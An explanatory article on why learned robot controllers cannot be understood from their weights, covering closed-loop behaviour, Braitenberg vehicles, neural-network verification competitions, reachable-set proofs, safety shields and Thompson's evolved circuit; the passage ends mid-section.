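# Why learned robot controllers cannot be understood by reading them, and what experiments can show about their behaviour

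## What a robot controller is, and when reading it is enough

A robot controller, which many papers call a policy, is the program or network that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. For decades engineers wrote controllers by hand, as rules that a colleague could read and check. Many of the newest controllers are neural networks, which consist of large arrays of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the robot does its task well enough. Anyone who has the file can print out the weights, but for a large network nobody can tell from them what the robot will do in a particular kitchen. Most of what people know about such a controller's behaviour comes from running it and recording what happens.

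Some controllers, however, can be understood just by reading them. They come first here because they show how much a reader has to know besides the controller itself.

### Sensors, motors and the closed loop

A robot's sensors measure quantities in or around it. A camera records light, an encoder in a joint records the joint's angle, and a distance sensor measures the distance to whatever is in front of it. Motors move the wheels, joints or grippers. The controller repeatedly takes the latest sensor readings, computes a command and sends it to the motors, often many times a second.

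Some controllers also have internal state, meaning stored numbers that carry over from one cycle to the next. A robot vacuum cleaner might count its collisions and return to its dock after the hundredth. The bumper gives the same signal at collisions 99 and 100, but the controller sends a different command. Predicting what such a machine will do requires its history as well as its current sensor readings.

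The motor commands also affect the next sensor readings, because they change the robot's surroundings or its position in them. Engineers call this cycle the closed loop. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots with learned components, gives two examples. An arm that reaches for an object may hide it from the camera, and a small push can reveal how an object responds to force, which no picture would show. A controller therefore cannot be judged against a fixed list of readings and correct commands, because a slightly wrong command changes the next reading.

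### One rule, worked in full

Suppose a wheeled robot drives down a corridor at 0.5 m/s. A sensor at the front measures distance every 0.1 s, the brakes slow the robot at 1 m/s², and the controller's only rule about obstacles is to stop if the front distance is below 0.3 m. Will the robot hit the wall at the end?

In the worst case, a reading arrives when the wall is just over 0.3 m away, so the rule does nothing. The robot travels another 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m before the next reading, when it starts to brake. A body that moves at speed v and slows at a steady rate a stops after v²/2a, here 0.25/2 = 0.125 m. We can therefore tell, without running the controller, that the robot needs at most 0.175 m to stop and will stop at least 0.125 m from the wall.

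The controller contributed very little to that argument, only the comparison and the number 0.3. The speed, the interval between readings and the strength of the brakes are facts about the robot and the floor. If one of them changes, the same line of code gives a different result:

| Situation | Travel before reacting | Travel while braking | Total | Result with the 0.3 m rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
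| As described | 0.05 m | 0.125 m | 0.175 m | Stops in time |
| Slippery floor, braking at 0.4 m/s² | 0.05 m | 0.31 m | 0.36 m | Hits the wall |
| Driving at 1 m/s | 0.10 m | 0.50 m | 0.60 m | Hits the wall |
| One reading every 0.5 s | 0.25 m | 0.125 m | 0.375 m | Can hit the wall, depending on when the reading falls |

The proof also rests on assumptions that do not appear in the table: the wall stands still, the computer and brakes respond without delay, and, most importantly, the number from the sensor is the distance to the nearest obstacle. That last assumption can fail if the corridor ends in a glass door. Many distance sensors send out light and calculate distance from the part that comes back. Most of the light passes through the glass and returns from the wall of the next room, perhaps 4 m away. The controller compares 4 with 0.3 and does not stop the robot, which drives into the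 door even though the code contains no mistake that a reader could find.

Glass is an extreme example of a common problem. Brown University's page *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"* says that a sensor's voltage hardly ever has a linear relationship to the quantity the designer has in mind, such as light level or temperature. Motors have a similar problem. A program can set a motor's voltage, but the resulting speed depends on the battery, friction, the load and the slope, many of which the robot can't sense. So people can tell what a robot will do by reading its controller only if they can follow how it turns sensor readings into commands, and also know from some other source how the readings relate to the surroundings and how the commands turn into motion. The stop rule is trivial to follow, but getting this other knowledge takes real work.

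### A machine with two wires

In 1984 the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg published *Vehicles*, a book of thought experiments about small machines of increasing complexity. One of the simplest, Vehicle 2b, has a light sensor on each side at the front and a motor-driven wheel on each side at the back. A wire runs from each sensor to the motor on the opposite side, and the more light the sensor receives, the faster that motor turns.

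One can work out where this machine goes from its wiring. If a lamp is ahead and to the left, the left sensor is closer to it and gives the larger signal. That signal goes to the right motor, so the right wheel turns faster than the left and the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp. The University of Worcester's *Ch6 Braitenberg Vehicles* goes through the same steps, and also those for Vehicle 2a, which turns away from the lamp because each sensor is wired to the motor on its own side. A two-wheeled vehicle turns left at a rate equal to the right wheel's speed minus the left wheel's, divided by the distance d between the wheels. With crossed wires of strength k, and sensor signals L and R, this rate is k(L − R)/d, which is positive whenever the left side is brighter. Uncrossing the wires reverses the sign.

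Both signals grow near the lamp, so the vehicle also speeds up and hits the lamp unless something stops it. Braitenberg called this vehicle aggressive and the one with straight wires a coward, to show how readily people use psychological words for behaviour produced by two wires.

Here too, reading has limits, because it is easy to derive which way the vehicle turns but hard to derive its exact path. According to UC Merced's *Little Vehicles Drive Big Ideas About Intelligent Behavior*, a recent book by the cognitive scientist Yoshimi and a mathematician takes 250 pages to work out the spirals and meanders that these simple vehicles can produce. In Braitenberg's Vehicle 4, the motor speeds up with more light only to a point and then slows down. According to notes from the University of Sussex, the behaviour of such non-linear machines is impossible to predict without running them. That is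 a little too strong, since a computer can calculate the path from the position of every lamp, but the calculation is itself a way of running the vehicle and covers only one arrangement of lamps at a time.

Braitenberg drew a general conclusion from his machines, which he called the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. Shalizi's review of the book, *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, explains that designing a mechanism that does something is easier than figuring out how nature has contrived to do it. Braitenberg's reason was partly logical. In a passage reproduced in Swarthmore College's *Lab 4* (2007), he argues that an observer who may not open the box can never determine the mechanism exactly, because there are "always many different mechanisms with identical behavior". He added the psychological claim that people who analyse a mechanism from outside tend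 to overestimate its complexity. The Swarthmore students had to test this claim by showing three people a group of light-seeking robots and noting what those people thought was going on inside the robots.

The law concerns inferring mechanism from behaviour. With a learned controller, it is also hard to infer behaviour from mechanism. A person can inspect every weight but cannot trace how the weights produce the behaviour. Braitenberg could read his vehicles because, as he wrote, they contained nothing that he had not put there himself. Nobody can read a learned controller that way, because training sets its weights.

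### How training produces a controller

Three methods are in use, often in combination.

In imitation, a person steers the robot through a task, usually by remote control, while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's commands. A training program then repeats the same steps many times: it feeds the recorded readings into the network, compares the network's command with the person's, and changes each weight slightly to shrink the difference. The amount of data varies enormously. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, lists a two-armed system from 2023 that learned fine manipulation from 50 demonstrations of each task, and a model from 2024 that used about 10,000 hours of robot data. A known weakness of imitation is that errors can build up in the closed loop. A small error takes the robot to a position that no demonstrator visited, where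 the network's next error is likely to be larger.

In reinforcement learning, the robot, or a simulation of it, acts on its own and receives a score. The training program makes actions that led to good scores more likely and other actions less likely. One recent variant, RECAP, first trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going, then rates each action by how much better it turned out than that estimate. It learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and moments when an expert stepped in. Its developers applied it to laundry folding, espresso making and box assembly. Kadam and Parsa report that on the hardest of these tasks it more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

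Artificial evolution improves controllers without correcting their individual commands. A program creates many controllers with different weights, tests them all, copies the better ones with small random changes and repeats the process with the copies. Braitenberg had this idea too. According to Shalizi, in the later chapters of Braitenberg's book someone picks up vehicles and copies them sloppily, and those that destroy themselves or leave the lab are no longer copied.

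With these methods, nobody writes down what the robot should do when it meets an obstacle. People choose the demonstrations, the score or the test of survival, and the procedure sets the weights. Afterwards, the weights normally stay fixed while the robot works. Gao and colleagues stress that new observations can change the robot's next action without changing any weights.

### A current example

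The largest learned controllers are vision-language-action models. A developer starts with a network that has already learned from images and text on the internet, and trains it further until it outputs robot motions. Google announced the first of them, RT-2, in July 2023. It had billions of weights, while its predecessor RT-1 had 35 million, according to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. By Kadam and Parsa's count, most recent models have between 3 and 7 billion. When researchers told the robot running RT-2 to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, it grabbed the can and moved it towards her photograph, although she appeared nowhere in the robot training data. Somebody who had watched every demonstration in that data would not have known that the controller could do this.

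One of them is π0.7, from the company Physical Intelligence, which Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe in some detail. It has about 5 billion weights: roughly 4 billion in the part that processes images and text, and 860 million in a smaller network that produces the motions. The inputs are

- pictures from up to four cameras, each with up to six earlier frames taken a second apart;
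- the positions of the robot's joints, present and past;
- a text with the task ("peel vegetables"), the current step ("pick up the peeler") and labels for the desired speed and quality;
- optionally, up to three generated pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

The output is a chunk of 50 future commands, each giving target positions for the joints or the gripper. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, and one pair of heavier industrial arms carries out 20. A PD controller then drives each joint towards its target, pushing harder the further away the joint is and damping the motion. This controller is a simple hand-written rule that a person can fully understand by reading it.

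The network runs much less often than 50 times a second. The robot executes 15 or 25 of the 50 commands before it switches to a new chunk, so at 50 commands a second it follows one plan for 0.3 or 0.5 s, during which new camera pictures have no influence. Computing a chunk takes between 38 and 127 ms on a data-centre processor. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) points out that if something bumps the arm in the middle of a chunk, only the joint motors respond, and they hold the commanded positions whether or not that is appropriate (last row of the table above). A gripper moving at 0.5 m/s covers 0.25 m in half a second, before any newer camera picture can alter its course. Developers can make the robot more responsive by shortening the executed part, but *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) notes that this requires more computation and creates more joins between chunks that the network generated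 separately.

Even the commands do not determine how the robot moves. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark of how such models cope with changes in the hardware set-up, replayed eight consecutive commands from another model, OpenVLA-OFT, in simulation at two rates, from the same starting position. The gripper travelled 4.8 cm at 20 commands a second and 17.4 cm at 5 commands a second. The weights and the commands were the same in both runs, so someone who had only the weights could not have predicted the distance.

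### Why there is no line for "stop"

Braitenberg's vehicle can also be written as a network, so being a network is not what makes π0.7 hard to read. The vehicle's two sensors and two motors allow four connections, so it has four weights, of which two are zero and two are k. It is easy to read because there are only four numbers and we know its inputs are the brightness on the left and the brightness on the right.

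Neither condition holds for π0.7. Its number of weights is over a billion times larger, and its most important inputs are pixels. A single camera frame of 448 by 448 pixels, with three colour values for each, contains about 600,000 numbers, and none of them is the distance to an obstacle. The rule "stop if the front distance is below 0.3 m" needs that distance as an input. If the network computes anything like it, it does so in its intermediate calculations, in a form that nobody chose or labelled.

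A robot running π0.7 stands still when successive commands give the position it is already in. The network computes those commands with the same multiplications, additions and weights as the commands for reaching, peeling and folding. An engineer can make the corridor robot stop earlier by changing 0.3 to 0.4, without changing anything else in the program. π0.7 has no corresponding number, and changing any one weight may slightly shift the commands in a great many situations. The network also builds each chunk of commands from random numbers, which it refines in five steps, so the same pictures can produce different commands each time.

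The nearest thing to a readable instruction is a label in the text input that marks whether the robot is making a mistake. The developers always set it to false when the robot is at work. During training, people had marked the stretches of recording in which the robot did something wrong, so setting the label to false steers the network towards commands like those in the unmarked stretches, but does not rule out mistakes. With this setting, π0.7 folded a shirt successfully in 80% of attempts on the industrial arms, for which it had no folding data. Expert operators who steered the same arms by remote control succeeded in 80.6%. π0.7 still failed in one attempt out of five, and a reader cannot tell from the weights which attempts will fail.

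Some users will not have the weights to read. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service in which outside developers upload their own data, the company adapts a model to it on its own computers, and the company's servers send the robot its commands.

Engineers can still put a hand-written stop rule between a network and the motors. The stopping-distance proof then applies to that rule, on the same assumptions about brakes, floor and glass, whatever the network commands. Mathematicians can also prove some precisely stated properties of a network's outputs. But a robot that always stops in front of walls may still drop the peeler or peel the wrong vegetable, and engineers have no line of code to check for those mistakes.

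## What can be proved from a network's weights

Static analysis means deriving what a program or network will do from its text or weights, without running it. The stopping-distance proof for the corridor robot was a small example, done by hand. For neural networks, computer scientists write programs called verifiers. A verifier takes a network and a specification, an exact statement of what the network must or must not do, and tries to prove that no permitted input breaks the specification. This often works within seconds for a small network with a few meaningful inputs. It gets much harder when the network is large, the controller acts repeatedly on its surroundings, or nobody can write the specification.

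### No method works for every program

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that limits all static analysis. He proved that if some programs have a given property of behaviour and others lack it, no checking program can correctly tell, for every program, whether that program has the property.

No program can determine, for every controller, whether it will ever ram the wall. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any given calculation ends. We would write a controller that keeps the robot still while it carries out the calculation and rams the wall if the calculation ends, then use the program to check whether that controller ever rams the wall. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every calculation, whether it ends.

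The theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular one, as with the corridor robot. For some very short programs, though, nobody has found a proof. One such program takes a positive whole number n, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. From 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. The Collatz conjecture is that the program reaches 1 from every n. Computers have confirmed this for every n up to more than 10²⁰, but nobody has proved it. If a robot had to finish this loop before braking, a reader could understand every line and still not know whether the robot brakes for every n.

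Most networks contain no such open-ended loop. They compute each command with a fixed number of multiplications and additions. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a checker for a single pass through a network. For common types of network, there are methods that always reach the right answer if they run for long enough, so the practical question is how long they take.

### Computing with ranges

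Many networks are built from units called ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Take a network with one input x, between 0 and 1, and two such units:

y = relu(x − 0.5) + relu(0.5 − x)

Let the specification be that y stays below 0.6. Testing a thousand values of x would leave all the values in between. Interval propagation instead calculates with ranges:

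- x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the first unit outputs something between 0 and 0.5.
- 0.5 − x also lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the second unit does the same.
- The sum y therefore lies between 0 and 1.

This range is certain to contain every value that y can take. If its upper end were below 0.6, that would prove the specification, but it is 1, so we can't determine from it whether the specification holds. The specification does hold, because y is the distance between x and 0.5, which never exceeds 0.5. Interval propagation overestimates y because it adds the largest outputs of the two units, even though one occurs at x = 1 and the other at x = 0.

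Splitting the input at 0.5 fixes this. For x between 0 and 0.5, the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 0.5, so y is at most 0.5. For x between 0.5 and 1, the second unit outputs 0 and the first at most 0.5, so y is again at most 0.5. Together, the two cases give the exact range of y, 0 to 0.5, and prove that the network meets the specification.

We can also prove a bound of 0.5 without splitting if we bound each unit by a straight line instead of a constant. For z between −0.5 and 0.5, relu(z) is never above 0.5(z + 0.5). The first unit is then at most 0.5x and the second at most 0.5(1 − x), so their sum is at most 0.5 because the x terms cancel. The best current verifiers combine straight-line bounds with splitting.

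### Why the cases multiply

For any input, each unit is either on, and passes its number through, or off, and outputs 0. If we know which units are on, the network is a linear formula whose output is easy to bound. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is 1,024 for ten units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

Verifiers avoid most of these cases. A unit whose input stays positive over the whole range needs no split, and if rough bounds prove the specification for one half of a split, the verifier can skip all the cases within that half. How much work remains depends partly on how the network is written. *ReluSplitter*, from George Mason University, creates test problems by rewriting a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more units that can switch between on and off. This makes the same property harder to prove.

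For some networks, no known method avoids the explosion. Guy Katz, Clark Barrett, David Dill and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". With true as 1 and false as 0, the unit relu(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds. The network has one such unit for each condition and adds up their outputs, so the sum is 0 exactly when all the conditions hold. (Some extra units are needed to exclude inputs between 0 and 1.) A verifier that can tell whether the sum can be 0 can therefore tell whether the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for checking all ReLU networks would give a fast method for all such puzzles, and for thousands of other problems for which people have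 sought fast methods for decades without success.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and the networks engineers care about may be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tried their verifier on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Each network has 300 units. Its five inputs describe the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories. Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write useful specifications, for example that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. In 2017 a single check took between seconds and days, and some did not finish.

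### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The same checks are now routine. A yearly competition compares verifiers on identical problems and comparable hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 116 seconds each. The property held in 139 cases, and in the other 47 the tools found a counterexample, an input that breaks it.

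The competition has grown quickly. In the previous round, described by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams worked on 16 regular sets of problems. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 regular sets, with 3,373 questions in total. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Some examples:

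| Networks | Weights | Numbers in the input | What the verifier must prove | Average time limit | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Rules about which advisory may or may not win | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for simple controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The certificate is valid everywhere in a region | about 90 s | 12 of 12 |
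| Generators of road pictures | 0.5–68 million | 5 | The picture shows a vehicle at the requested distance | 17 min | 20 of 21 |
| Photo classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to the pixels do not change the label | 100 s | 160 of 200 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The picture generators include the largest networks in the table, but a verifier needs to cover only a small range for each of five input numbers. A photo classifier has thousands of inputs that can all vary at once.

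The 94% also depends heavily on the choice of questions. Almost a third of them concern sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and about 4,000 weights, but the questions about photo classifiers exclude those that a basic method could already answer. So the figure is useful for comparing tools, but it is not the chance that a verifier will settle a question about a new robot.

Most verification problems for image networks concern local robustness. The verifier takes one picture that the network labels correctly and tries to prove that the label stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. One set of problems, MetaRoom, is closer to robotics. Its networks recognise objects in indoor scenes, and the verifier has to prove that the label stays the same when the camera moves slightly. These movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth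 of a degree, which is less than a robot's camera moves when somebody closes a door.

Training a network to make proofs easier tends to make it worse at its job. One classifier design was trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. When the proof had to cover pixel changes of up to 2/255 of full brightness, the classifier labelled 83.5% of the test photos correctly, and for 66.0% a verifier could also prove that no such change would alter the label. When the proof had to cover changes up to four times as large, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

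If a verifier reports a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network on that input and seeing whether it breaks the specification. A report that no counterexample exists can't be checked this way. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had a language model write it over two months. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to deliver each proof in a form that a separate, simpler program can check.

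A proof may also fail to carry over to the robot because most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while a computer rounds after every operation. Two processors may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. The organisers had to settle on one exact version of the software that runs the networks, because inputs very close to the boundary of a specification can pass on one machine and fail on another.

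### Following the loop

A bound on a single command does not yet tell us where the robot goes, because each command changes the next sensor reading. To cover a whole run, researchers compute reachable sets:

1. They choose a set of starting states, such as all positions within 10 cm of a mark.
2. They bound the commands that the network can give anywhere in that set.
3. With the robot's equations of motion, they compute a new set that contains every state in which the robot could be at the next reading.
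4. They check whether the new set touches a forbidden region, and if it doesn't, they go back to step 2 with the new set.

If none of the sets touches the forbidden region, no run from those starting states enters it during the time covered. A careful analysis also bounds the motion between readings. This is a proof only if no set is too small. The sets may be too large, but each step starts from the previous set, so the excess compounds.

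For example, a robot starts within 1 m of a line, on either side, so its position x lies between −1 and 1. At each step the controller moves it by u = −0.2x, a fifth of the way back to the line. The new position is x + u = 0.8x, so the true range shrinks by a fifth each time. After 50 steps the robot is within about 0.014 mm of the line.

Interval propagation treats x and u separately. Given x between −1 and 1 and u between −0.2 and 0.2, it puts their sum between −1.2 and 1.2, ignoring the fact that u always points back towards the line. The computed range grows by a factor of 1.2 at every step, so after 50 steps it is about 9,100 times as wide. According to this analysis, the robot could then be 9.1 km from the line, when it has in fact practically reached it.

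Good tools avoid most of this growth by keeping formulas for how the command depends on the position. They also split the starting set into pieces and follow each piece separately. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on 12 control problems. In one problem, a car with a learned cruise control follows another car, which suddenly slows down. The network has five layers of 20 units, and its inputs include the gap and the difference in speed. The cars start between 79 and 100 m apart. All four tools proved that the gap stays large enough for the next 5 seconds, and the slowest needed 3.2 seconds of computing.

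The tools did less well on a drone that has to climb to a given height and stay there. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that it does. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach proved it only for a starting set that was a hundred times narrower in each of six dimensions. On a spacecraft docking problem, no tool completed a proof for the full starting set. Simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's computed set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, a speed limit that changes with the distance to the other craft.

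Every network in this comparison has at most a thousand units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The solved and unsolved problems are essentially the same as in 2025, though one tool is now much faster.

### Size is not the only obstacle

π0.7, the vision-language-action model described earlier, has about 5 billion weights. The largest network in VNN-COMP is a photo classifier with 138 million, and some of the questions about it involve changes to only one pixel. For closed-loop proofs the gap is far wider. It's tempting to conclude that faster computers and better algorithms will eventually make π0.7 provable. But even a verifier with unlimited speed would need a specification and a model of the robot's surroundings, and for π0.7 we have neither for most of what matters.

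To prove that the arm never moves quickly while a person is in the image, we would have to specify which combinations of 600,000 pixel values show a person, and nobody can do that. We could train a second network to recognise people and use its output in the specification, but then we would have proved only that the arm slows down whenever the second network detects somebody. Local robustness proofs avoid this problem by starting from an image that a human has already labelled, but they cover only images with nearly the same pixel values.

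Another way around this difficulty is to have a network generate the pictures. One set of problems in VNN-COMP concerns a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The network comes from Sydney Katz and colleagues (2021), who put a picture generator in front of the controller in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. The generator turns four numbers into a camera picture: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that stand for other variation in the scene. Generator and controller together form one network with four inputs, so a specification can include the distance from the centre line directly. A proof covers only the pictures the generator can produce. It takes experiments to find out whether the camera on a real taxiway, with puddles and low sun, delivers pictures like these.

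Modelling the surroundings is a separate problem. In ARCH-COMP the organisers supply exact equations for the car, drone or pendulum, but nobody has such equations for peeling a wet carrot. Even with good equations, a small change in assumptions can reverse the result. Three tools proved that a learned controller brings a pendulum into its target range in time, assuming that the controller takes a reading every 0.05 seconds and holds its command between readings. The fourth tool can only handle a controller that reacts continuously, and under that assumption the same weights fail the specification.

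Another ARCH-COMP problem shows this with a human pilot. Small networks advise the pilot whether to climb or descend, and each advisory leaves the pilot some choice of acceleration. For one initial rate of climb, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft avoid a near-collision if the pilot always picks the middle of the allowed accelerations. If the pilot always picks the worst allowed one, the aircraft come too close. The networks' weights contain no information about which acceleration a pilot will choose.

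### Controllers that are easier to prove things about

If we cannot prove much about the controllers we have, we could build different ones. People have tried this in several ways.

One is to train the controller together with a certificate. The best-known kind is a Lyapunov function, which assigns every state a number V that is 0 at the goal and positive elsewhere, and that must fall at every step. For the robot that moves a fifth of the way back to the line, V = x² will do, since the next value is (0.8x)² = 0.64x². We only have to check one step, for all x, to know that the robot approaches the line however long it runs. We don't have to follow a growing set of states through 50 steps. A safety certificate similarly marks out a region that contains no forbidden state and that the robot cannot leave in a single step.

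For harder problems, the certificate is a small network. Training does not guarantee that it is valid, so a verifier has to check it. In VNN-COMP, the best tools settled all 12 questions about certificates for standard control tasks, and half of the certificates were invalid. These tasks have between two and six state variables, and the proof again needs a model of how the robot moves. Another set of questions concerns a drone flying in two dimensions. Its proposers replaced the drone's equations with a small network trained to approximate them, because this is easier for verifiers to handle. A proof of stability then holds for the approximation, and someone still has to show that the real drone is close enough to it.

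A developer can also train a controller to be easier to verify, without a certificate. ARCH-COMP includes two controllers of the same size for a robot that must drive around an obstacle. The developers trained one in the usual way, on single states, and the other on whole sets of states. CORA needed 412 seconds to prove that the first controller reaches its goal without touching the obstacle, and 2.3 seconds to prove the same for the second.

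Distillation replaces the network with something people can read. A training program runs the network in many situations, records what it does and fits a decision tree to the records. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as "is the pole leaning more than 0.1 to the right?", with a command at the end of each branch. If the tree then drives the robot, we can read or verify the tree instead of the network. But a small tree often controls the robot less well than the network, and a tree with 10,000 branches is not much easier to read than the weights. The questions also have to be about meaningful quantities, because a question such as "is pixel 40,317 brighter than 0.6?" doesn't help people understand what the robot is responding to.

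If the network keeps driving the robot and the tree only explains it, the tree proves nothing about the network, because they may disagree in a situation that the records don't contain. Wang, Xiao and colleagues used trees as explanations in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, fitting one to each of several units inside small networks. In a simulated running robot, one unit followed the phases of the gait, and another was most active when the robot was about to lose its balance. These findings help in deciding what to monitor, but the researchers fitted the trees using the simulator's record of the robot's state, which a physical robot may not have.

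Some researchers instead keep the network small from the start. In *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed to Learn Simple Robotic Control?* (2018), Hasani, Lechner and colleagues used the wiring of the reflex that makes a tiny worm back away from a touch. The circuit has 11 neurons and 28 connections, and they trained only the properties of these, such as connection strengths. On a simulated balancing task, the circuit scored 1,169, against 1,187 for a conventional network with a standard training method. It also learned to park a wheeled robot in simulation and then parked a real one. The wiring seems to matter, because circuits of the same size with random wiring did much worse on average. Wang and colleagues later found that networks with this type of wiring needed smaller trees than the other designs they compared, with 3.9 branches per unit on the running task against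 5.7 for an ordinary network.

The parking robot, however, received its position and orientation as numbers. A robot with a camera needs another network to turn pixels into a few quantities first, and this network is usually much larger than the circuit it feeds. The readable circuit then handles only what comes after the hardest part of the job. Even 11 neurons can be hard to analyse if each follows a differential equation, as these do.

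The most practical option may be to check the network's commands with a simple program, like the hand-written stop rule described earlier. If a command could make an accident unavoidable, the program sends a safe command instead. For the corridor robot, the stopping-distance formula limits the speed to about 1.9 m/s at 2 m from the wall and 0.68 m/s at 0.3 m. The program passes on either the network's commanded speed or this limit, whichever is lower. The proof does not involve the network, so the network's size doesn't matter.

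This approach covers only hazards that someone has thought of and that the sensors can measure. It also makes the robot slower or more hesitant, because the program must always allow for the worst case. An intervention can put the robot in a position that never occurred in training, where the network may behave worse than before. Finally, the program needs a safe command to fall back on. A wheeled robot can usually brake, but a drone that stops its motors falls, and an arm that freezes while pouring boiling water keeps pouring it.

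## Why the surroundings must be studied along with the controller

The closed-loop proofs about cars and drones needed equations of motion as well as the weights. Any other way of predicting what a robot will do also needs more than the weights, because the controller, the robot's body and its surroundings produce the behaviour together.

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, illustrated this in his 1969 book *The Sciences of the Artificial* with an ant walking home across a beach. The ant goes round a pebble, climbs a small dune at an angle, then turns again, and its path looks hard to explain. Simon argued that the ant is quite simple and that its path is complicated mainly because the beach is. Even if we knew everything about the ant's nervous system, we couldn't draw its path without a map of the beach.

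Only part of this argument applies to large learned controllers. A network with 5 billion weights is not simple, so we can't attribute most of the complexity of its behaviour to the kitchen it works in. But we still need a map of the kitchen to understand that behaviour.

In *Quantitative Description of Robot-Environment Interaction Using Chaos Theory* (2003), the roboticist Ulrich Nehmzow and the physicist Keith Walker describe behaviour more generally as the joint result of the robot's hardware, its task (usually meaning the control program) and its environment. An experimenter can change one of these, keep the other two fixed and see how much the behaviour changes.

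### A circuit that used more than its wiring

It can be hard to tell where the controller ends and its surroundings begin. The clearest example is an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson produced by artificial evolution at the University of Sussex, described in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996). He used a chip made of small logic cells whose functions and connections can be set by software. The circuit was confined to a corner of 10 by 10 cells, and 1,800 bits describe their settings completely. It had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by putting out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

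This would be easy if the circuit had a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided no clock or other extra parts. A cell passes on a signal in less than 5 billionths of a second, while one wave of the lower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, so the cells had to measure waves lasting about 200,000 times longer than their own delay.

The procedure started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string into the real chip, played ten half-second tones to the chip, and scored the string by how much the chip's average output voltage differed between the two pitches. It kept the best string for the next generation and bred the other 49 from the better strings, with random changes. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked without visible errors. The full 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

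Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He first traced every connection that could lead to the output, which left only about half of the cells and wires. In a second test, he fixed the outputs of as many cells as possible at a constant 0 or 1 without making the circuit worse. Only 32 cells had to stay active, but some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, so an engineer reading the complete wiring diagram would have judged them useless. Fixing some of these unconnected cells in a corner of the circuit caused stray pulses or a slight delay. Fixing another severely damaged performance, although its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields, but he did not establish which.

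The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C that the chip had gone through during evolution. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones was no longer steady.

When Thompson moved the best circuit to a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. He did not test a second chip in this paper, although people often retell the experiment as if the circuit had failed on one. He expected problems with other chips, and planned to evolve future circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

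Most robot controllers run on digital processors, which engineers design so that warmth and neighbouring circuits do not change the results. Apart from small rounding differences, the weights of π0.7 therefore give the same commands for the same inputs on a hot day. Motors, gears, cameras and floors are not guaranteed to behave as consistently. Training rewards whatever works on the robots and in the rooms used, as Thompson's procedure did with the chip. The controller may therefore rely on a loose joint or the light from a particular window, without either being listed in the weights.

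### How small errors grow

Even with a good model of the room, we have to know precisely where the robot starts. Suppose it heads straight for a table leg, and its controller passes obstacles on whichever side has more room. If we move the starting point by 1 mm, the robot may pass on the other side and, a few seconds later, be half a metre from where it would have been.

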